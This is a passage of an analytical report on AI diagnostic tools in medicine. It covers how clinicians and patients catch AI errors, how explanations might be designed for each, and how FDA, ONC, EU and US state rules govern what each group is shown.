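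Setting (c) has no second reader, so safety depends on whether the user follows the wrong label. Columbia DBMI describes a related problem for doctors, the "persuasively misinformed" patient who arrives convinced of an AI's wrong diagnosis. The doctor then has to work out what is wrong and also talk the patient out of a false belief. But a patient whom the app has wrongly reassured has no reason to make an appointment, so doctors don't see her until much later. Doctors therefore learn more from misinformed patients about false alarms than about missed cancers.

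### Do patients catch errors that clinicians miss?

Some patients notice mistakes in their medical records. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of patients at three US health systems that let people read their doctors' visit notes online. Of the 22,889 patients who had read at least one note, 21.1% had found something they considered a mistake, not counting spelling, and 42.3% of that group thought the mistake was serious.

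Bell and colleagues sorted 356 descriptions of mistakes that patients called very serious. Diagnoses came up in 27.5%, medical history in 23.9%, and medications or allergies in 14.0%. Another 6.5% were notes about the wrong patient, and 3.4% confused left with right, in one case naming the wrong eye for an operation. A pianist who had seen a doctor about hand pain found a note saying there was no such pain. Some patients said their notes recorded physical examinations that had never happened.

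The patient knows most of these facts firsthand. She needs no medical training to know which hand hurts or whether anyone listened to her chest, while a clinician who reads the note later can't easily tell that it is wrong.

Other surveys found somewhat lower rates. In *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 17.8% of 445 patients had noticed an error, and in *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 12.4% of 210 had. The types of error were similar. In *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*, the most serious error patients described was most often in their medical history.

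Bell and colleagues counted patients who had noticed at least one mistake, but they don't know how many mistakes the notes contained, so these percentages don't show what share of mistakes patients catch. If every note had an error in it, 21% would be a poor result. They also didn't check the reports against the records, and some of the reported mistakes may have been disagreements between doctor and patient. Only 21.7% of the people they invited replied, and those with something to complain about may have been more likely to reply.

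Patients also differ in their ability to notice mistakes. Among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 25.6% reported a mistake, compared with 12.0% of those whose education ended at high school or earlier. The more educated group's notes are unlikely to contain twice as many errors. More encouragingly, people in poor health were nearly twice as likely as healthier people to report a serious mistake, although their notes may have been more complicated.

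The evidence applies best to AI systems that write about the patient. Many clinics now use *ambient scribes*, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the visit note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports errors from a Dutch-language clinic. The scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). After one patient described their cancer history, the draft included advice to continue chemotherapy, which was outside the cardiologist's field. A patient could spot either error at once. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and formally assessed 356 of them for safety. Patients who read their own notes could check some of the others.

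The evidence applies poorly to diagnoses. The person with the mole can notice that the clinic photographed the wrong one, or that the record doesn't mention that it has grown since spring. But she can't tell from knowing her own body whether the mole's border means cancer. Patients in the survey did report wrong diagnoses, but in several of the published examples they could check the diagnosis against something definite, such as a test result or their knowledge that they had never had the illness. A patient whose mole is newly labelled "harmless" has nothing similar to check the label against.

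A patient who finds a mistake also needs a way to report it to someone who will act on it. Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund (2026), in *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, studied a Swedish service that let patients attach comments to their notes. In the Uppsala region, where patients could share these comments with clinicians, 659 of about 400,000 residents left 1,655 meaningful comments over six years. Of these comments, 35.7% pointed out something inaccurate or missing, such as "It's the left foot, not the right."

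The low number probably reflects the design more than a lack of mistakes. Patients had to switch the function on at every login, and few people knew about it. A small symbol alerted clinicians to a comment, but they weren't legally required to read it. Sweden removed the function at the end of 2021 when the technology behind it became obsolete. Several patients in the American survey were also exhausted or frustrated by trying to get an error corrected, and one said it had taken months. Showing patients the information a system holds about them improves safety only if a staff member is responsible for responding.

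### Should each reader get a different explanation?

A dermatologist and her patient can catch different mistakes, which suggests giving them different information. Imrie and colleagues support this view by listing the questions each group asks. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* divides readers more finely, by what they know and the contexts in which they know it, and separately by their long-term goals, which it breaks down into shorter-term objectives and specific tasks. A nurse checking her own mole at home knows more medicine than her neighbour, but both have the same task of deciding whether to see a doctor. On this view they could share the advice about what to do next, even if the nurse could use more detail about the reasons.

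Xu and colleagues conclude from their experiment that a single explanation for everyone is "not only suboptimal but potentially hazardous". Their results support this only indirectly, because lay people and physicians already received different explanations. The researchers told the language model to write for "a lay person" or for "a general medical expert with basic dermatology knowledge", depending on the group. Nobody received the other group's version, so the experiment can't show whether matching the explanation to the reader helped.

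It does show that adjusting the wording isn't enough. Apart from the reader and the disease, the two sets of instructions were nearly the same. Both called for short reasons for the label the classifier had already chosen, and neither called for evidence against it. Lay people received text worded for them and still followed wrong labels. To make a system safer, separate versions have to differ in what they help the reader do.

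Readers with the same training also respond differently to the same explanation. Chanda and colleagues designed theirs for dermatologists, and about a quarter of them still did worse with it than with the label alone. Some of those declines were probably due to chance, but they are a reason to doubt that knowing a reader's profession is enough to decide what to show them.

Xu and colleagues suggest adapting the system to each person, for instance by asking a very trusting user how confident she is before she finalises a diagnosis. A clinic could find out who trusts the system too much by mixing in old cases with known diagnoses. An app used at home can't easily do this, because it rarely receives confirmation of whether a mole was a melanoma.

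### Judgment before advice

The simplest way to protect a clinician's independent judgment is to hide the AI's output until she has recorded her own answer. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. One group saw the AI's output with the image. The other recorded provisional answers before seeing the output and could then change them.

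Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Delaying the output reduced its influence without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Those who saw it immediately gained very little, even though the AI was more accurate than they were, because they also followed its mistakes.

Showing radiologists the AI's answer only after they had given their own didn't make the task take longer, which removes one common objection to the delay. But radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds when the AI disagreed, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion in those cases. They seem to have anchored on their own first answer instead of the AI's. They also found the AI less useful, so a hospital that adopts this order may have trouble persuading staff to keep to it.

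Anchoring was minimal for findings that were critical or life-threatening to the dog. If the same is true of doctors and melanoma, the order of work may matter least for the most serious mistakes. The study is too small to establish that. Its radiologists also saw only labels and confidence scores, so it doesn't show how the order affects people who also read a persuasive explanation.

Fogliato and colleagues report mixed results from earlier experiments with lay people. In one, people who answered before seeing the advice relied on it less when it was wrong. Another found a marginal improvement in performance, and a third, like the mole experiment, found no difference.

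If clinicians make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, there therefore needs to be a rule for what happens when the two disagree. Xu and colleagues propose that the system automatically request a second human opinion when its suggestion substantially changes the user's first assessment. The veterinary study suggests also requesting one when the clinician keeps her answer despite the AI's disagreement, since she is unlikely to do so herself. In primary care, this could mean sending the photograph to a dermatologist whenever the physician and the classifier disagree, instead of booking an appointment for every such patient.

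Another possibility, which Zewe reports, is for the AI to suggest other conditions to consider after the user has answered, instead of giving a verdict. A physician who had typed "eczema" might see "Lyme disease" as something to rule out. This could help him catch an omission without telling him that he was wrong. None of these experiments tested the idea, and a system that always suggests another disease could lead to many needless tests.

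### Different screens for the clinic and the home

For clinicians, Xu and colleagues suggest a short explanation in routine cases and more evidence, which could include similar cases or features that conflict with the AI's diagnosis, when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. Showing this evidence automatically is better than putting it on a second screen that she may never open. She has to enter her diagnosis first so that the software can detect a disagreement. This approach doesn't help when she and the AI make the same mistake, so a clinic might also show the conflicting features in a random sample of cases where they agree.

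A screen for a home user should help her decide what to do, since she can't check a diagnosis. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as wanting health AI that is sometimes able to tell people not to rely heavily on its answer. He would also like it to prepare them for an appointment, so that they arrive with what they noticed, what they learned, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. For a mole, the screen could contain:

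- the suggested action, such as showing the mole to a doctor within two weeks;
- how many melanomas out of 100 the app misses, and which skin conditions it can't recognise;
- changes that call for a doctor whatever the result, such as growth or bleeding;
- a dated photograph and a few questions to take to the appointment.

This screen leaves out the reasons for the label, and nobody in the mole experiment saw one like it. Plain error rates might protect people better than a confidence score did, or people might skip over them to the word "harmless".

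An even more cautious app would never tell users that a mole was harmless. It would tell them either to see a doctor soon, or that it had found nothing definite and they should see a doctor if they were worried. Nobody would then put off an appointment because the app had called a melanoma harmless. But the app would no longer help lay people recognise harmless moles, which was the one clear benefit the AI gave them. A health service with enough dermatologists might accept that loss. Where people wait months for an appointment, unnecessary visits by worried users also delay diagnosis for people who have melanoma.

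### A summary that the clinician releases

Patients in a clinic can get a written summary that the clinician has checked first. After a biopsy, it might read: "You told us the mole on your left forearm had grown since spring. Software flagged the photograph. Dr Lee examined the mole and found an uneven edge, so she removed it for testing." The patient can correct the arm or the season if either is wrong, and she learns whether a doctor examined the mole in person.

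The evidence for this design comes from related uses of AI. *For the record*, a review of AI in clinical documentation, reports that AI-written summaries in plain language improved patients' understanding of their eye care. It also warns that fluent drafts can leave out or invent details that would change treatment. Clinicians therefore have to check the drafts, which takes time. The family doctors in *Ambient scribe in general practice* had to review and adjust nearly every AI summary. Almost all of them said the tool got the physical examination wrong, so they typed that part themselves.

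A tired doctor with twenty summaries to approve may also stop reading them closely. This is automation bias again, except that the doctor relies too much on the AI's summary instead of its diagnosis. The patient is a useful second check because she reads only one summary and knows what happened. But she has to feel able to object if, for example, the draft describes a mole examination that never took place.

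### Conflicting versions and unintended readers

The most obvious objection to separate explanations is that they can contradict each other. If the dermatologist's display highlights the dark centre of a mole but the patient's letter attributes the result to its edge, the patient may reasonably conclude that one explanation is wrong. Such contradictions could easily arise if a language model writes each version separately, since its text varies from one attempt to the next.

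Hiding the clinician's version from the patient is neither realistic nor desirable. According to Bell and colleagues, more than 44 million patients in the US could already read their doctors' notes by 2020. One patient in their survey found that the summary of a pathology report listed two lymph nodes with cancer, while the detailed report listed three. The physician had read only the summary. The patient noticed the discrepancy because they could read both versions, and the third node changed the stage of the cancer and the treatment options.

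Developers can reduce accidental conflicts between the clinician's and the patient's explanations by building both from one record of the facts, including the label, the estimated risk, the cut-off, the data used and who examined the patient. The dermatologist could see the risk as a number beside a magnified image, and the patient could see the same number in a sentence. Only the wording and the amount of detail would differ. If the two versions still disagreed about a fact, staff would know that one contained an error and could check the fact against the record.

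Testing is a harder problem, because a version that is safe for one reader may mislead another. Each version needs a trial with its intended readers that includes enough wrong outputs to show whether they notice the errors, and this takes many participants. The 623 lay participants in the mole experiment were too few to settle either of the two differences behind the break-even point. A developer with versions for dermatologists, family doctors and patients would need three such trials, and arguably new ones after a major change to the model or the text. Small companies are unlikely to pay for that voluntarily. A shorter list of fixed messages for patients would be much cheaper to test than new prose for every mole.

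Even a well-tested version will reach people it wasn't designed for. A patient may open the dermatologist's report on her phone, a mother may use an app tested on adults to check her son's back, or a family doctor may inherit software bought for specialists. Developers can't prevent all of this, so every version, including the one for dermatologists, should include the error rate, the conditions the system can't recognise and advice on when to see a doctor. Specialists can quickly skip this information, but a patient reading her report at home may have no other warning that the system's label could be wrong.

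## What the law requires clinicians and patients to be shown

Developers have little commercial reason to write and test separate explanations for clinicians and patients, so what each group sees depends partly on what the law requires. American and European lawmakers have both focused on professionals. Patients mostly get just a notice, and many don't get one.

### Software that a clinician can check

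In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The agency explains the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026. The software has to meet four criteria:

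1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Criterion 4 gives legal force to the idea that reasons protect a reader who can check them. But it doesn't affect the mole classifier, which is a device anyway because it analyses a photograph. The FDA's list of devices includes software that uses an image of a skin lesion to determine whether it is malignant. Chest X-ray systems are devices too because they also analyse images. Most products that come with heat maps therefore don't qualify for the exemption, however good the heat maps are.

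A program that can use it might read a patient's diagnosis and laboratory results and list treatments for kidney failure. To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the developer give the clinician:

- the program's purpose, its intended user and the patients it is for;
- the information it needs, with instructions on how to obtain it and why it matters;
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, so that she can judge whether it suits her own patients;
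- the relevant facts about this patient, and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value.

Only the last item changes from patient to patient. The rest would fit on a model card, as would most of what clinicians asked for in the interviews. The FDA does think it helps to see how the program applied its logic to the patient. In the kidney example, the screen shows which criteria in the practice guideline the patient meets and whether any expected test result is missing. A doctor can check that against the guideline, which exists independently of the software, but has no comparable reference for checking a heat map.

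Developers may use other methods. Under the guidance, they should avoid overloading the reader by putting the most important information first and making more detail available. Several researchers recommend this layered design.

The weakness of criterion 4 is that a developer can satisfy it by supplying the right information, even if clinicians catch no more errors as a result. In the experiments described earlier, clinicians often accepted wrong outputs even when shown the reasons for them. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases". Such a test would be much more informative if it included some deliberately wrong recommendations.

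### Why urgent software fails

The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet criterion 4, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It also says automation bias gets worse in an emergency. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it lists every measurement behind the warning.

Software that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events can escape enforcement, but the same software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The guidance gives no general rule for the time in between. The law firm Covington noticed the same gap in the 6 January version, which the current one replaced. According to its *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), that version moved the limit on urgent uses from criterion 3 to criterion 4 but left "time critical"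 undefined, and the agency's overall approach stayed the same.

Software that fails a criterion isn't banned, but the FDA can regulate it as a device, which may include reviewing the evidence before it goes on sale. The exemption thus lets a clinician's review replace the FDA's. If she has no time to review the advice, the FDA keeps its authority. For tools used in urgent decisions, this comes close to what Ghassemi and colleagues want, which is to rely on testing instead of explanations. But the FDA doesn't review every device before sale, and its guidance isn't binding.

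### Software that advises patients

The exemption covers only advice to health professionals. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, no matter how clearly it explains them. One of the FDA's examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes. The mole classifier on a phone analyses an image and advises a lay user, and either is enough to make it a device.

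The FDA may choose not to enforce device rules against some of this software, since it has policies of not enforcing them against functions it considers low-risk. Covington listed consumer-facing tools among the subjects missing from the early January guidance. The current version has a paragraph on them, in which the FDA mostly refers developers to older policies and promises to add examples. General chatbots are harder to classify because the definition of a device depends on the maker's intention. A chatbot that nobody markets for diagnosis may fall outside the definition, even though many people use it to decide whether to see a doctor.

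Older labelling rules do cover lay users. A company that sells a device directly to the public generally has to supply directions that let a lay person use it safely for its intended purpose. Devices that only a licensed practitioner may order or use are exempt. For a mole app, safe directions would surely include when to see a doctor regardless of the app's result, but it is not clear that they would include the reason for that result.

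The FDA went further in 2024, when it published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* with the Canadian and British regulators. The audiences it lists include both the people who use a device, who may be professionals, patients or caregivers, and the people who receive care with it, which is the same distinction as between a lay user and a patient. The regulators define transparency as communicating appropriate information about a device's purpose, development, performance and, when available, its logic, and they advise fitting that information to the audience. These principles are not legally binding, so a company that tells patients nothing does not break the law merely by ignoring them.

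### Model cards in health records

Many predictive tools reach clinicians through electronic health record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies these systems. Providers need a certified system to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so ONC's certification rules matter to nearly every hospital.

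ONC's 2024 rule, HTI-1, required developers to provide what amounts to a model card, with entries called "source attributes", by 31 December 2024. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, lists the developer and funding source, the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers also had to state whether the tool used demographic data or social factors affecting health. Healthcare Dive adds known risks and how the developer maintains the tool.

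The health department wanted clinical users to have a consistent baseline of information about the algorithms they use, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. The rule gave patients no right to see that information.

Clinicians might also have had to look for the plain-language description, since developers could display it directly, put it on a deeper screen, or link to it. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC urged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!" That advice suggests ONC expected the information to be easy to miss.

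### Why ONC removed them

On 28 October 2026, ONC published a final rule called HTI-5, which takes effect on 28 December. It removes the source attributes and the requirement that developers manage the risks of predictive tools. According to a National Law Review article, this is the rule's most substantive change to decision support.

One reason ONC gave was that developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to the National Law Review. When ONC proposed the change in December 2025, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's wish to deregulate AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. More generally, ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), aims to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation.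 ONC expects developers to have "more time to support providers' specific technological needs", as quoted in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

The report of low use is believable, even though clinicians in the interviews asked for this kind of information. But it comes from developers, who aren't neutral because they bear the cost of writing the entries, and the requirement had been in force for less than two years.

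Low use by clinicians also doesn't show that the information was useless. A doctor doesn't need to reread a description of the training data before every prescription. The few people who decide whether to install the tool need it most, and they may read it once. The chest X-ray network that failed at Stanford, for example, was trained only on images from one hospital. A note saying so would have given staff elsewhere a good reason to test it on their own patients first. ONC could have kept the source attributes and named purchasing and safety committees at hospitals as the main readers.

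Critics fairly complain that model cards have not been shown to be useful, but this may be due as much to missing research as to missing benefit. Most experiments on clinicians have tested explanations of single outputs. A trial of model cards would have to compare which systems hospitals buy and how they monitor them afterwards, which takes far longer than a one-hour experiment in which doctors read X-rays.

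The American Hospital Association opposed the change and asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Other hospital and clinician groups objected that without standard disclosures, providers would have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

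In its published response, ONC addresses a broader version of this complaint, that the rule as a whole would shift costs from developers to their customers. ONC replied that customers probably pay for the removed functions already, and that separate charges would let them see what each one costs. That reply is reasonable for optional software features but less so for facts about a predictive model, because a hospital can't easily judge the value of a description of the training data before reading it. ONC also assumes that developers will spend their savings on innovation and not on lower prices.

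Developers may keep supplying the information, and hospitals can demand it in their contracts. A large hospital group probably has the bargaining power to do so, while a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the developer provides. The National Law Review article notes that FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws still apply to some predictive tools. In its 2024 advice, ONC said the source attributes could help clinicians meet one of those nondiscrimination duties. Clinicians may now have to find the same facts without the attributes. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6.

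Patients also lose out, though only indirectly, when clinicians aren't told how a tool was tested. If a woman with dark skin asks whether it was tested on people like her, her doctor won't be able to answer.

### Europe's AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk either because Annex III of the Act lists its use or because it is, or forms part of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, including the one on medical devices. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it needs such an assessment.

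Which route applies decides what the patient can learn.

| Provision | Who receives the information | What they receive | Which high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The deployer, such as a hospital | Instructions on purpose, accuracy, limits and human oversight | All, including diagnostic devices |
| Article 26(11) | People about whom the system makes or assists decisions | Notice that the deployer is using the system | Annex III only |
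| Article 86 | A person whom a decision significantly and, in their view, adversely affects | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements | Annex III only, with one exception outside health care |

Annex III includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services. It doesn't include diagnosis in general. Article 13 therefore applies to the mole classifier, but the patient has no right to notice or explanation under the other two articles. The same is true of most diagnostic devices, unless their use appears in Annex III.

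Suppose an emergency department's triage software gives a man with chest pain low priority, and a second program then classifies his X-ray as normal. Under the Act, he is entitled to notice of the first program and, if the triage decision harms him, to an explanation of its role. He has neither right for the second program, although a missed finding on the X-ray could harm him just as much.

Article 13 requires developers to give professional users a fair amount of information. The system must be transparent enough for a deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any capacity the system has to explain its output, but only where applicable, so a developer could comply without explaining individual cases. Article 14 separately requires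 a design that helps the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias, though awareness may not be enough for them to resist it.

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the instructions that Article 13 requires are not meant for a person checking her own mole at home. EU medical device law partly fills this gap by requiring instructions that the intended user can readily understand. For chatbots, Article 50 of the AI Act also requires that people be able to tell they are dealing with AI, though most people who open a chatbot already know this.

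Hospitals and developers also have more time to prepare than the Act first gave them. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk classification, so patients presumably can't use it much before the end of 2027.

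### A court's account of a good explanation

The fullest legal description of an explanation for lay people comes from a dispute about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how the check had worked and didn't get a proper answer.

In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in the case, C-203/22, on what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles such a customer to know. Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, sets out the main points:

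- The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.
- Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation.
- If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

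The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful as well as readable. The written explanations in Xu and colleagues' experiment would probably fail, since the language model that wrote them had no information about the classifier's calculation. Publishing the classifier's millions of settings would also fail, because they would be faithful but unreadable. A list of inputs with their Shapley values might pass if someone put it into plain words.

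The court's suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed the result works better for credit decisions than for assessing photographs of moles. A customer who learns that a higher income would have changed the result can check whether the company recorded her income correctly. A patient can check a medication list in the same way. But no one can usefully describe in a sentence how a photograph would have to differ, and a patient who learns what would have changed her risk score might mistake that for treatment advice.

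The ruling applies to only part of medicine. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* connects it to Article 15 of the GDPR, on access to personal data, and to Article 22, which covers decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right would very likely arise if software refused to renew a prescription and no human looked at the request, but it normally doesn't when a dermatologist examines a mole and decides on a biopsy, because the decision is hers.

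A doctor who nearly always follows the software falls between these cases. In SCHUFA, an earlier credit case, the same court held in 2023 that producing a score can be an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it. A patient could argue that her doctor relied on a label in the same way. She would have trouble proving it, because the evidence is mostly what the doctor was thinking, and hospitals seldom record how often doctors overrule a system.

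The European rules give patients the strongest right to an explanation when no clinician was involved in the decision. When a clinician was formally involved but did little more than approve the AI's output, a patient who wants to challenge the decision has a weaker claim and less information.

### Notice laws in California and Texas

Neither the FDA's guidance nor ONC's rules oblige an American clinic to tell patients that it uses AI. Some states have stepped in.

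California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. They must tell patients that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed.

The law doesn't cover the mole classifier's label, because the classifier doesn't generate messages. If a language model then drafts a letter about the result and the dermatologist reviews it, the law doesn't require anyone to tell the patient about either system.

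Texas went further in two laws. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers who use AI in a health service or treatment to disclose it by the day they first provide that service or treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. A dermatologist in Texas who uses the classifier has to tell the patient even if she examines every mole herself, but she doesn't have to say how accurate the classifier is or whether she agreed with it.

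The Texas approach is closer than California's to what most Americans told Pew they want. California's is based on the assumption that a clinician's review makes the notice unnecessary.

### Is a notice without reasons worth having?

A notice that only discloses the use of AI does very little for informed consent, because it leaves out how far the doctor relied on the system, the evidence supporting it and what it is designed to achieve. Spector-Bagdady and London worry that, at worst, a clinic may treat the notice as permission to use a tool it hasn't checked.

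A notice that AI was used does more for a patient who wants to challenge a result, because she can't question software she doesn't know about. Even the European right of access is little practical use to someone who has no reason to suspect an automated decision. A notice lets her ask whether the doctor looked at the mole in person, although it doesn't give her grounds for a challenge. The most useful part of the California law is probably the instruction on how to reach a human, because she then knows whom to ask. Texas could easily add the same instruction.

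A notice is also more helpful when it is specific. A clinic in Texas could probably comply by adding a sentence about AI to the forms that every new patient signs. Once nearly all clinics use some AI, patients will learn almost nothing from that sentence. "Software assessed the photograph of your left forearm on 3 March" is hardly longer, and a patient whose mole was on her right arm could notice the mistake.

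A notice that AI wrote a summary gives the patient a similar reason to read it carefully. California doesn't require the notice if a provider has reviewed the summary, presumably because lawmakers trusted the review, but the doctor would lose nothing by still telling the patient that AI wrote it.
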